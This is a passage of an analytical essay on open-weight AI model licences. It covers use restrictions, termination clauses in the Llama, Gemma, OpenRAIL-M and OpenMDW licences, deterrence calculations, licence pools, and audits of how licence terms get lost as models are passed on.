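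The tool also shows how a careful user can breach a list of this kind by accident. Every licence includes a clause that allows medical use under professional oversight with any required certification. About 43 of the 308 also include an optional clause requiring "external, human validation" of the advice. A hospital whose own doctors check the model's work might satisfy the first clause and break the second, depending on what "external" means.

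*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team, compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all simply prohibit a use, with only a few caveats. The clauses list topics but omit the tests needed to decide a real case.

### Three bans on harassment

BigScience, Google and Meta all forbid harassment, but in different words. Meta's wording comes from its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The lower rows of the table apply a plain reading of each version to three situations.

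| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals or groups" | "methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |
| A harsh but honest restaurant review | Arguably forbidden as disparagement | Allowed | Allowed |
| A threatening letter that the writer never sends | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Arguably forbidden, because the rule concerns generating content |
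| A chat app that ignores bullying by its customers | Unclear | Forbidden, because the company lets others do it | Forbidden, for the same reason |

None of the three defines harassment. A drafter could use a narrower test, such as continuing to message someone who has asked the sender to stop. That would be much easier to prove, but it would miss a single death threat or a campaign of posts about the victim that the harasser never sends to them.

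The rule on disclosing machine-written text shows that a drafter can narrow a ban without abandoning it. BigScience's first licence forbade generating text in any context without a notice that a machine had written it. In the discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenRAIL-M's ban applies only when the user also places the text in some context, such as a bot's posts, and the licence generator's version requires that context to be public. An unpublished laboratory experiment without the notice would breach BigScience's first licence but not the generator's version.

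### How Llama licences end

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) contains both automatic and discretionary triggers. Under clause 5.c, a licensee automatically loses its licences on the day it sues anyone, claiming that the Llama materials or their outputs infringe its rights. Under clause 6, Meta "may terminate" the agreement if the licensee breaks any term, including the policy on forbidden uses.

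Clause 5.c resembles AV1's but is harsher. It covers copyright and other rights as well as patents, so a novelist who sues Meta claiming that Llama's output copies her book loses the right to use Llama. It also covers counterclaims. If Meta sued a company and the company countersued, claiming that Llama infringed its patents, the company would lose its licence. AV1's clause makes an exception for a company that is responding to a suit.

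Clause 6 gives Meta wide discretion. The agreement requires no warning, gives no time to correct a mistake, and makes no distinction between using Llama to plan an attack and forgetting to display "Built with Llama" on a website. Meta can also overlook any breach. However, the clause applies only if the licensee "is in breach", so a licensee who thinks Meta is wrong can ask a Californian court to decide.

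Google drafted its Gemma terms the same way and "may terminate" them for any breach. It also reserves the right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, uses that it "reasonably believes" violate the terms. That is a lower standard than an actual breach, but the right has little effect on a file on someone else's computer. OpenRAIL-M has no clause that ends the licence for misuse. Its patent licence ends if the user brings a patent suit over the model, but its copyright licence is "irrevocable", even though, according to the preamble, the restrictions exist so that licensors can act against misuse. BigScience could still argue that the licence does not permit a forbidden use, but that argument would face the difficulties with conditions on use under copyright.

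All three licences forbid harassment, but none ends automatically because of it. Meta and BigScience made termination automatic only in response to a lawsuit. The three licences therefore offer no precedent for adapting AV1's clause to misuse.

Llama's wording on deletion also leaves a gap. Clause 6 requires licensees to delete the model when the agreement ends, but it is not on the list of clauses that survive termination, so a former licensee might argue that the duty ended with the agreement. Google's list of surviving clauses includes the duty. If a lawsuit ends the Llama licences under clause 5.c, the agreement itself appears to continue until Meta terminates it, so the duty to delete may not arise.

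Both companies have since released newer models on other terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the model's release under Apache 2.0, praising the licence's "well-understood terms", so the list of forbidden uses applies only to earlier Gemma models. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released that smaller model under Apache 2.0 in August. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta released the much larger Muse Spark in October, with conditions. RAIL licences covered 24% of licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, but the team's later study, with data from 2025, puts the figure at 12%. The number of RAIL-licensed models kept rising, but the number of models under other licences rose faster.

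### Who decides that the licence has ended?

If misuse alone cannot end the licence, some further event must determine when it ends. A drafter has four main options.

| What ends the licence | What it catches | What it misses | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own decision | Anything the developer hears about, within days | Misuse that nobody reports | The developer invents a pretext to cut off a competitor or critic |
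| An arbitrator's finding | Disputed cases with evidence on both sides | Users whom nobody can identify or who never agreed to arbitrate | A rich party makes the process too expensive for a poor one |
| A court judgment or a regulator's decision | Conduct serious enough for the authorities to act | Lawful uses that the licence forbids, and everything before the ruling | A government convicts its critics |
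| A checkable act, such as publishing the model without its licence | Breaches that leave a public trace | Most harm that happens in private | Users arrange their conduct to stay just outside the definition |

A developer can act quickly, but it often has to rely on one side's story. Suppose Ana's former partner sends the developer screenshots of abusive messages, and Ana replies that he made them with the same model. The developer has no power to question either of them or to search a computer. It may also have its own interest in the outcome. Llama 4's policy forbids failing to "appropriately disclose" the known dangers of an AI system, which is so broad that Meta could probably find a breach by almost any large licensee. A licensee that competes with Meta has to trust Meta not to look for one.

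An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to accept. Arbitration is usually faster than going to court, and under a 1958 treaty courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the result. But an arbitrator has power only over people who agreed to arbitrate. Ana accepted the terms, but Ben did not, and European consumer law often protects private individuals from arbitration clauses. If the developer of a free model has to pay for every arbitration, it will bring very few cases, and if users have to pay, many will give up even when they're innocent.

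A court judgment is the closest match to a patent suit, because it is public, has a date and names a person. But a fraudster might use the model for three years before being convicted, and by then a better model will probably be available. Linking the licence to the law also brings in every country's laws. OpenRAIL-M forbids any use that violates "national, federal, state, local or international law", so a journalist who used the model to write an article that her government had banned would be in breach. A drafter can reduce this risk by listing which offences count, such as fraud and computer crime, and which countries' courts count.

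Rules that depend on checkable acts work best for distribution. Anyone can see whether a company has uploaded a modified model without the licence text. Meta's policy also withholds the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, and a user's address is easier to check than their motives. Rules about conduct can rarely use such a simple test. A limit of 10,000 unsolicited emails a day would be easy to apply, but a spammer could evade it by sending 9,999 from each of several companies.

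The drafter also has to decide who may start the process of ending a licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell, a lawyer, could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the other company had to. Mitchell thinks a stronger licence would let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions. Victims usually have the evidence and a strong reason to act, while a developer may have neither. But letting anyone start the process would attract false accusations, so it makes sense only if a neutral person decides whether the licence ends.

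### Warnings, corrections and research

AV1's clause ends the licence without a warning or a second chance. That is reasonable when a company files a lawsuit, which it does on purpose, but much less so when a hospital employee skips a check. Contractor and colleagues advised licensors to consider how serious each type of breach might be and how a licensee could correct it. A notice may be enough for an inadvertent breach, but some breaches do irreversible damage.

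Version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute programs under it to share the source code, ends the licence automatically at the first violation. A company that left out the source code by mistake could not be sure of getting its rights back, even after publishing the code. Version 3, from 2007, also ends the licence automatically but lets violators regain their rights. Those who stop the violation get their rights back provisionally, and permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of their stopping. First-time violators who correct the problem within 30 days of a notice also get their rights back permanently.

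The GPL's right to correct a violation works for source code because a company that publishes its code a month late has still given people what it owed them. Someone who stops harassing a former partner after 29 days has not undone the harm. A right to correct violations therefore makes most sense for duties that a licensee can resume, such as medical supervision or disclosure, and least for deliberate attacks on other people.

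Safety research creates the opposite problem, because researchers have to break the rules to study the model. For example, they have to ask a model to write malware to find out whether it will. Llama 4's policy forbids creating malicious code and removing safety measures, with no exception for research. Google's policy also forbids attempts to get round safety filters, though its ban on sexually explicit material exempts content for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. The RAIL generator's medical clause permits internal research with independent oversight. Licence writers therefore know how to make such exceptions, but have left them out where safety researchers most need them.

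A research exception needs limits, since a criminal could also claim to be doing research. It is better to base those limits on what the person does, such as whether they keep dangerous output away from real targets and report what they find. Limits based on a person's job or university would exclude independent researchers, who find many security flaws. The exception should not require a long wait before publication. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but this matters less for open weights because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

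### Rewriting AV1's termination clause

The simplest way to adapt clause 1.3 is to replace the patent suit with a forbidden use and keep the rest. Suppose a developer forbids four things: harassment, spam, medical use without supervision by a qualified clinician, and creating malware. Its first draft might read:

> If any Licensee, its Affiliates or its agents use the Model, or a modified version of it, for a Prohibited Use, all licences of that Licensee end immediately, as of the date of that use, unless the use was necessary to enforce this Licence.

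AV1's clause has two exceptions, and the draft keeps only the second. It drops the first, which lets a company answer an AV1 lawsuit with one of its own, because a licence shouldn't let people answer harassment with harassment. Four cases show how the draft works.

A spam company might use the model to write two million advertising emails a week. Under the draft, which forbids spam, its licence would end with the first one. The company could reply that the emails are not spam because the recipients ticked a box on a partner's website. The draft does not define spam, and neither do Meta's and Google's policies, which also forbid it. Nobody has the job of deciding, so the company could keep sending emails, and the developer would have to go to court to establish that the licence had ended.

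Suppose doctors at a hospital use the model to draft summaries of test results and check each one before it goes to a patient. One understaffed weekend, a ward sends out eleven summaries without the check. The hospital's licence ends with the first of them, although nobody notices. From then on the whole hospital uses the model without permission, including wards that check everything. If the hospital belongs to a group, the other hospitals lose their licences too, because the draft licence also counts misuse by affiliates. It takes that wording from AOMedia, which included affiliates to stop companies from suing through a subsidiary.

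Suppose a safety researcher asks the model for malware to measure how often it refuses, and runs the results on an isolated computer. The draft makes no distinction between her and a criminal. The exception for enforcing the licence does not cover her, because she is testing the model, not another licensee. A cautious university would probably tell her to study a different model.

An anonymous malware writer downloads the model, creates malware on his own computer and sells it under a false name. His licence ends automatically on the first day, as the draft intends, but he doesn't know or care, and neither the developer nor anyone else can tell that it has ended.

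So the draft punishes the hospital and the researcher far more than the spammer and the criminal, since only the first two care about having a valid licence. The main fault is that the licence ends at a moment that nobody can identify. A revised clause can tie it instead to a document with a date:

> (a) The Developer may send a Licensee written notice of a Prohibited Use, with its evidence.
>
> (b) Within 30 days, the Licensee must either stop that use and explain how it will prevent a repeat, or ask for an arbitrator.
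>
> (c) The licence ends on the thirtieth day if the Licensee has done neither, or on the day an arbitrator rules against it.
>
> (d) A Licensee who created malware to attack others, or who received a notice about the same use in the past two years, must ask for an arbitrator or lose the licence, even if it stops the use.
>
> (e) Testing or studying the Model is not a Prohibited Use if the person takes reasonable care to protect others from harm.
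>
> (f) A Licensee is responsible for an Affiliate's use only if the Licensee ordered that use, or knew about it and let it continue.
>
> (g) When the licence ends, the Licensee must stop using the Model and delete it. This duty continues after the licence ends.

The developer should also define spam, for instance as bulk advertising to people who have not agreed to receive it from the sender. Giving notice before terminating the licence is also safer under copyright law.

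The hospital gains the most from the revision. When it receives a notice, it restores the checks, writes to the developer and keeps its licence, and the rest of the group is unaffected. But the developer will probably learn of the problem only if an employee speaks up or a patient is harmed. The parties could still disagree about what supervision means, for example whether a doctor has to read every summary or only a sample.

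The spam company now has to respond, and will probably ask for an arbitrator. The arbitrator can ask for proof that the recipients agreed to hear from the company itself, and a ticked box on a partner's website may not be enough. If the arbitrator rules against the company, its licence ends on a date that nobody can dispute. This could take months, during which the company can keep sending emails, and it can then continue with a model under the MIT licence.

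The researcher can do her work, and her university's lawyers have a clause to cite. Her protection depends on the words "reasonable care", which are open to dispute. If she publishes a method of removing the model's safeguards and criminals use it, the developer might claim that she was careless. Looser wording would protect her better but would also give the malware writer a better excuse. The arbitrator would have to distinguish the researcher from the malware writer by what each did with the malware.

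Against the malware writer, the revised clause works more slowly than the first draft and no more effectively. The developer has no address to send him notice. It could treat a notice on its website as delivered, and the licence would end thirty days later, but he would keep using his copy. If investigators identify him, prosecutors can charge him under computer-crime laws whether or not he still has a licence.

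## What users give in return and what they stand to lose

The revised termination clause sets a definite date on which a licence ends, but that date matters only to people who want to keep their licence. Companies that ship AV1 usually do, because the licence covers patents they need. In return, they license any patents of their own that AV1 needs.

### Why AV1's exchange works

In the earlier example, Arden, Bexley and Corby each owned patents needed for AV1 and sold products that relied on the other two's patents. Arden wouldn't mind losing its licences if it sold no AV1 products, and the others would get nothing from it if it owned no patents.

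Many AV1 licensees are small companies with no patents. AOMedia's members can accept this because every extra device that plays AV1 makes the format more useful to them, and a company without patents can't sue them for infringement. Most people who download a model, including Ana, also have no patents. Her promise not to harass anyone is worth a lot to a potential victim but little to the developer. The developer may benefit if she recommends the model or later pays for a hosted version, but the licence doesn't require her to do either.

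### Four things a developer could ask for

The nearest equivalent to AV1's exchange is a promise by users not to sue the developer or other users for patent infringement over running the model. Most users own no AI patents, so only the companies that do would be giving anything in return. The promise would also need a limit, since a chip maker won't give up all its patents for one free model. AOMedia's test based on its official software would adapt well. The promise could cover any patent claim that people infringe by running the published weights with the published code.

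A developer could instead require anyone who distributes a modified model to release the new weights on the same terms, as the GPL does for source code. This is also reciprocal, since people give back the same kind of thing they received, and people without patents can take part. They give up more than they would under AV1's terms, though. An AV1 company lets others use its patented methods but can keep its own code secret. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on patient records could not safely publish the weights, since models sometimes memorise their training data. If the duty applies only to people who distribute the model, the hospital can keep its version private, but so can a company that sells hosted access to its own version. The developer would also have to write a new licence rather than add a list of forbidden uses to the GPL, because, as Chae and colleagues note, the GPL and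 similar licences forbid extra restrictions on later versions.

A duty to pass on the use restrictions is not reciprocal, because the developer receives nothing it can use. If Ana gives Ben the model with the list of forbidden uses attached, this benefits people Ben might otherwise harm, who have given nothing in exchange. AV1 distributors must also include the licence text, but recipients learn from it about patents they may use for free.

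If users report incidents and safety findings only to the developer, they are doing unpaid work in return for the model. If the developer shares the reports with all licensees, each user contributes a little and learns from everyone else. For example, one hospital might report that the model confuses two units in blood tests, and the others could then add a check. Even users with no patents or modified weights can contribute in this way.

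Reporting an incident can put a licensee's own licence at risk. A hospital that reports sending out eleven unchecked summaries gives the developer evidence for a notice of breach, so its lawyers will advise it to keep quiet. The licence should therefore stop the developer from using a licensee's own prompt report to end that licensee's rights, unless the misuse was deliberate. The developer should also withhold some findings, such as a new way of removing the model's safeguards. Chae and colleagues suggest that model-sharing sites could collect reports of misuse from their users. The developer would then receive reports from people other than the person at fault, which is the only way it would hear about Ana.

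### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has already included a termination clause like AV1's in OpenMDW, a licence that covers model weights. Contributors from Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped write it, according to the foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025).

People accept the licence by exercising the rights it grants. They may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", free of charge, under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in those materials. The Model Materials are the network's weights and design, plus any data, documentation and software the provider supplies under the licence. A developer who licenses every right that might apply doesn't have to decide which one protects weights, but the licence can't create a right that doesn't exist.

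The only clear duty is to keep the licence text and relevant notices when distributing the materials. The licence does not restrict outputs. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, confirms that it does not limit fields of use or require people to share modified models on the same terms.

The licence ends for anyone who files, maintains or voluntarily joins a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright. This applies whomever they sue, unless the suit responds to a corresponding suit against them. The Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of the licence in May 2026 and submitted it in August to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. The table compares the text in that submission (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*) with the AV1 licence.

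| | AV1 licence | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents that distributors must license to others | Their own necessary claims | None |
| Suits that end the licence | Patent suits over AV1 | Patent or copyright suits over the model materials |
| Suits by affiliates | Count | Not mentioned |
| Exceptions | Answering a suit, or enforcing the licence | Answering a suit |
| What the suing party loses | Patent licences from all holders | All rights under the licence, including copyright |

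The first row shows the biggest difference. If Arden sued Bexley under the AV1 licence, Bexley could defend itself with its licence to Arden's patents. If Arden sued Bexley over a model under OpenMDW, Arden would lose its right to the model, but Bexley would have no licence to Arden's patents. OpenMDW therefore has AV1's defensive termination but not its exchange of patents. A company could also try to avoid OpenMDW's termination clause by having a subsidiary sue, which AV1's wording prevents.

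### Why version 1.1 added copyright

In version 1.0, reproduced in SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, only patent suits ended the licence. Dolan, a senior vice-president at the Linux Foundation, says the purpose of such clauses is symmetry, meaning that nobody should rely on a licence while arguing in court that the licensed materials are unlawful. In 2004, the likely threat to software was a patent claim. Developers now train models on large bodies of existing work, so they mostly expect copyright claims. Corporate lawyers asked for the change, and NVIDIA's model licence already had a similar clause.

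Unlike Llama's terms, the licence does not end when a user claims that a particular output infringes copyright. A novelist could therefore sue over a chapter the model produced and keep her licence, as long as she didn't claim that the model itself infringed. In practice the two claims are hard to separate, because her lawyer would probably want to argue, as GEMA did in Munich, that the output proves what the model contains.

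Pamela Chestek, a lawyer taking part in the review, objected that copyright infringement, unlike patent infringement, requires copying. Under version 1.1, a programmer who sued a developer for deliberately taking her code would lose her licence to the model. Dolan replied that the programmer could still claim damages and ask a court to stop distribution of the model. He compared the clause to the dispute over SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing Linux itself.

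Fleming (2026) raises a practical problem in *For Approval*, which is that people who sue may need the model to produce evidence for their claim. Another participant in *For Approval* adds that nobody can read weights like source code, so a rights holder has to use the model to find out whether it contains their work. Claimants could gather evidence before filing, but they may not know in advance what the other side will dispute. An exception for using the model to gather evidence would solve this and place little burden on developers.

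As with any licence for weights, losing it hurts the novelist or the programmer only if some legal right covers the weights.

### Could the clause cover misuse?

A developer could add a sentence to OpenMDW forbidding harassment. Because the grant is already "subject to your compliance" with the agreement, the developer could then argue that a harasser has no permission at all. That would be an automatic trigger of the kind that failed in the first draft, and the Glider ruling would still be an obstacle to a copyright claim based on it.

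The review shows how easily a drafter can add a duty to the grant this way without meaning to. One paragraph makes recipients "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Dolan calls it a disclaimer that imposes no duty. Sado (2026), in *For Approval*, finds that reading more natural but thinks it reasonable to doubt it, and proposes adding a sentence to say that the licence does not require anyone to clear third-party rights. Anyone adding use restrictions to a licence with this wording should state which duties, if breached, can end the licence.

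The Linux Foundation's reasons for its trigger don't apply to misuse. A spammer who uses a model isn't claiming that the model is unlawful, so the clause has no contradiction to prevent. Dolan also rejected an exception for people who sue in good faith, because every plaintiff would claim it and "a license term cannot adjudicate motive". Enforcing a ban on harassment often requires judging motive too.

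### Who uses OpenMDW

A census by OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the licence, counted 48 groups of model releases under it at the end of August 2026, excluding copies and conversions of the same models. They came from 12 groups of publishers. NVIDIA accounts for 30 of the releases groups, and the others include Arcee AI's Trinity models, Poolside's Laguna coding models and a family from BAAI, a Chinese research institute. NVIDIA says in Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1* that the licence gives organisations more confidence to build on its models. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run them, so it profits from wide use, and its example may not persuade a developer that earns money from the model itself.

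Chae and colleagues' January 2026 breakdown of permissive licences on the 500 most-downloaded models does not include OpenMDW. The breakdown predates version 1.1, but it suggests that the most popular models were not yet using the first version. None of the reviewed sources cites a case in which the clause has ended someone's licence.

### When losing a licence deters

Dolan defends the copyright trigger partly by arguing that a developer with a genuine claim loses little by giving up the licence, because many other models are available. That is a fair answer to Chestek, but it also means that losing the licence is a weak threat.

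The threat deters someone who weighs costs against benefits only if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that someone detects the breach and enforces the penalty, L is what the person then loses, and G is what they gain from the breach. L is the difference between keeping the licence and using the best alternative, including the cost of switching. A model can therefore be extremely valuable to a user while L is small.

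The table gives three cases with invented figures. In the first, Arden considers suing Bexley over AV1. In the second, a spam company uses a model whose licence forbids spam, though the company could switch to an equally good model under the MIT licence. In the third, a medical software company considers skipping the clinical checks that its model's licence requires. A regulator has approved the company's product with that model, so switching would mean applying for approval again.

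| | Arden | Spam company | Medical software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach (G) | $30 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of detection | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of enforcement after detection | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Combined probability (p) | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Loss (L) | $150 million | $30,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $120 million | $1,500 | $400,000 |
| Deterred? | Yes | No | Yes |

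Arden's lawsuit is public, so detection is certain. Arden would have to remove AV1 from its phones or risk suits from every patent holder. Its actual gain would probably be less than $30 million, because Bexley can rely on its licence. For a patent owner that sells no AV1 products, L would be zero.

Better detection would not deter the spam company, which would lose $30,000 and gain $200,000 even if the developer always caught it and enforced the licence. If the combined probability of detection and enforcement were 5%, the loss would have to exceed $4 million to deter it. The company can also use the MIT-licensed model from the start and send the same emails without breaching any licence. A use restriction might then prevent breaches of the licence without preventing any spam.

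Termination works on users like the medical company, because they are easy to find and have built their businesses around one model. The calculation leaves out damages, fines and harm to a company's reputation, which would increase L. Those losses also fall mainly on known companies, and an anonymous spammer avoids them as well as termination.

### A pool with shared termination

A single developer can do little to increase L, but several might do more together. Suppose ten developers publish their new models under a common licence. If an arbitrator finds that a user has broken one developer's terms, the user loses the licences from all ten.

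This copies the AV1 term under which Arden loses Corby's patents after suing Bexley. But a phone that uses AV1 needs a licence to every essential patent, so losing any one of them is serious. The spam company needs only one good model, so losing ten hardly matters if an eleventh does the same job.

Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (61.4%) had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. If the developers of all 106 models with use policies formed a pool, a user expelled from it could still choose among those 307. Many of them are too small or too old to replace a leading model, so the percentage is a poor measure of how good the alternatives are. But the spam company needs only one adequate substitute, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is available under the MIT licence.

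With the same invented figures, the spam company's expected loss stays at $1,500 if good permissive models are available outside the pool. If the pool instead includes every model good enough for the job, expulsion would cost the company $1.5 million. At a 5% probability of expulsion, the expected loss is $75,000, still well below the gain of $200,000. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, the pool would also have to raise that probability above 13%. Even then, the company would bear the loss only if it stopped using the copies it already has, which depends on a court order or its own compliance.

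A pool could work without complete coverage if its models were far ahead of the rest, but such a lead may not last. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a little over four months. If developers outside the pool trailed its members by a similar margin, an expelled user would fall only a few months behind.

Recruiting enough developers would be hard, because each would gain by staying out. An outsider could attract the users the pool had expelled and those who dislike its terms. Developers that joined could not take back the Apache licences on their earlier models, so at first the pool would compete with its own members' older work. Outsiders weaken AV1 too, but its members hold essential patents that make them hard to avoid, and a pool of models would have nothing comparable.

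The members would also need a right they could enforce, because if copyright doesn't protect the files, ten licences to them are no more enforceable than one. A contract could help if users accepted it by clicking and it let every member enforce the terms, much as the mouse label lets Caribou enforce its terms. Members would then need to recognise an expelled user who came back under another name, which is hard when anyone can download the files.

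Many developers also sell access to models they host, which makes a more practical penalty possible. Members of a pool could agree to close an expelled company's accounts or refuse it early access to new releases. This would hurt the company immediately and doesn't depend on copyright in weights, but it would not affect someone who only runs downloaded copies and wants nothing more from the members.

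Experience with software licences suggests that people may object to a pool. Dolan recalls that early licences from IBM, and later one from Facebook, could end over patent claims unrelated to the licensed software. Facebook's was highly controversial, and the company moved its React library to the MIT licence in 2017. The trend since has been for licences to end only over claims about the licensed work. The Common Development and Distribution License, approved in 2005, ends a suing user's rights from every contributor, but only for the program at issue. OpenMDW is narrow in the same way. In a message quoted by Sado, Dolan states that each release has its own agreement, so a suit over one model doesn't affect a licensee's rights to another.

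A pool would also make a mistake more damaging for the user. The hospital that sent out eleven unchecked summaries could lose every model it uses, including those from developers that had no complaint. Members should therefore jointly terminate a user's licences only for a short list of deliberate and serious acts, such as creating malware to attack others, and only after an arbitrator has ruled. An expelled user should be able to appeal and to apply to return after a fixed period. Even with these limits, competition authorities might object to rivals jointly refusing to license a customer.

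## Carrying the terms downstream and detecting breaches

Many people who run an open-weight model get it from someone other than its developer. They download a compressed or fine-tuned copy that a third party uploaded, or they use an application that runs the model in the background. A licence that ends on misuse can affect them only if its terms reach them and someone notices the misuse.

### Two ways to reach later users

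A developer who wants the terms to follow the model from Ana to Ben can write the licence in two ways. Ana can license the model to Ben herself, but must include the use restrictions in his licence, which is largely how RAIL licences work. Or the developer can license Ben directly, as AV1's patent holders do, so that Ana only gives him the file.

If Ana leaves out the terms when she passes on the model, Ben never receives them, and neither does anyone who gets the model from him. If each person passes the terms on nine times out of ten, they get through four steps in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Ben's agreement is with Ana, so the developer may be unable to enforce it unless the text gives the developer that right, as the mouse label does for Caribou. If Ana loses her licence, Ben may lose his too, because his permission came through hers.

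Direct licensing avoids these problems for AV1, because a television maker keeps its rights whatever its chip supplier does. The television maker also has a good reason to learn about the licence, since it would infringe the patents without one.

Ben has no such reason unless some legal right covers the weights. If copyright does, direct licensing is clearly better than passing terms on, because Ana cannot give away rights she doesn't have. Ben would infringe if he copied the model relying on an MIT label she had wrongly attached. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer needs a contract with Ben. Direct licensing means the developer doesn't depend on Ana passing on the terms, but Ben still has to accept an offer in a text file he may never have opened.

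Modified models cause another difficulty because people often combine models with different licences, whereas AV1's licensors all use the same text. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT, which lists three parents on its page but has 19 ancestors. The ancestors' terms include Meta's Llama licence, a ban on commercial use and a duty to share modified versions on the same terms. With direct licensing, a user might need permission from every developer in the family, and some of their terms conflict.

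A drafter can still combine the two methods at little cost. Three paragraphs would extend the revised termination clause:

> (h) Everyone who receives the Model, or a modified version of it, receives a licence to the Developer's rights directly from the Developer, on these terms.
>
> (i) Anyone who passes on the Model, or a modified version, must include this Licence and name the original Model.
>
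> (j) A recipient's licence does not end because the person who supplied the Model has lost theirs.

Paragraph (j) protects a hospital if its software supplier turns out to be a spammer. Paragraph (i) is the most likely to fail because it depends on thousands of people completing paperwork.

### Four audits of licence labels

Researchers have measured how much of that paperwork gets done, and three of the audits come from a team led from Queen's University in Canada. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that load popular models and compared each program's licence with the model's. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application and checked whether the files contained the licence texts and copyright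 notices that permissive licences require. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 such chains to see which kinds of licence survive. Han and colleagues compared the licence labels of 908,449 related models on Hugging Face.

These audits produced striking percentages, but each is a share of something different.

| Audit | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
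| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 35.5% have conflicting licences | 362,424 links between a model and a program that loads it |
| Same | 0.4% keep the model's type of licence | Links from models with AI-specific licences, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on missing texts | 95.8% lack the full licence text | 4,077 permissively licensed models in the 28,724 chains where every item has a permissive label |
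| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026, on lost labels | 62.3% include an item with no declared licence | All 232,270 chains |
| Same | 4.2% keep the model's type of licence | Steps from a model with an AI-specific licence to an application, in chains where every item has a known licence |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | 55.46% have at least one problem | All 908,449 models |

The 0.4% figure may be weaker evidence that distributors fail to pass terms on than it appears, because most programs that load a model do not contain it. For example, a developer may publish 200 lines of code under the MIT licence, and that code fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs. The MIT label on the code is correct, and users download the weights from a page that shows Meta's terms. The researchers still count this as a conflict because they assume that an application must include the model's licence even when its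 own code has another. Whether a licence requires that depends on its wording and on whether the developer distributes the weights.

The conflict rate depends heavily on their choice of rule. It fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when they checked the same links with the European Commission's licence-comparison tool, which has no rules for AI-specific terms. Their own software could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of them look like careless labelling. Still, the 0.4% figure shows that application developers almost never repeat a model's restrictions, so people who use a finished application are unlikely to learn about them from its licence.

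The later figure of 4.2% is ten times higher but leads to the same conclusion. One reason for the difference may be that the 2026 study includes only models that declare their training data, which 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. One example in the study is StarCoder, a model for writing code that has a RAIL licence. Of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence, 314 do not carry the restrictions forward.

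The 62.3% figure mostly reflects a few well-known datasets with no declared licence and has little to do with use restrictions. One of these datasets, the image collection ImageNet-1K, feeds into 1,709 of the applications. The study also counts vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, so some of these datasets and models may have a licence that the method could not recognise.

The audit of missing texts covers only permissive licences, which require only notices, so it tests the easiest duty a distributor can have. Only 3.2% of the models, about 130, had both a licence text and a copyright notice. Among the applications that used such models, 5.75% kept the notice, but 74.2% of the applications had complete paperwork for their own code. Programmers evidently know how to license software, but few treat models as licensed.

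### Relabelled models

Han and colleagues audited modified models, not the programs that call them, so their work is the best guide to what happens when people republish weights. Their headline figure combines serious and trivial problems. Most of it comes from missing or inconsistent labels, which affected 50.6% of the models. In 13.2%, restrictive terms that applied to an earlier model in the family had been lost, for instance when someone relabelled a version of Llama as Apache 2.0. The two groups overlap.

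The pattern varies with the kind of modification. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Among adapters, 56.67% lacked a licence, compared with 4.49% of the models they were written for. An adapter is useless without the original model, whose page usually shows a licence, so the missing adapter licences matter less than they seem to. But a fine-tuned model is often a complete replacement for the original. In 8.05% of fine-tuning steps, the developer replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Han and colleagues suspect that people who put money and private data into fine-tuning believe the result is entirely theirs.

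That 8.05% is a share of all fine-tuning steps, including those that started from a model without restrictions, so the rate among restricted models must be higher. If a quarter of the steps had started from a restricted model, for example, almost a third of those would have dropped the restrictions.

### Missing paperwork and forbidden use

None of these audits measures misuse, so even if every distributor had passed on the terms perfectly, the audits would not show how many users obeyed them. The researchers examined public labels and files, whereas the evidence of harassment and spam is in private messages, customer accounts and police reports. Someone may use a mislabelled copy of Llama only to sort recipes, and a harasser may keep Meta's full licence with the model.

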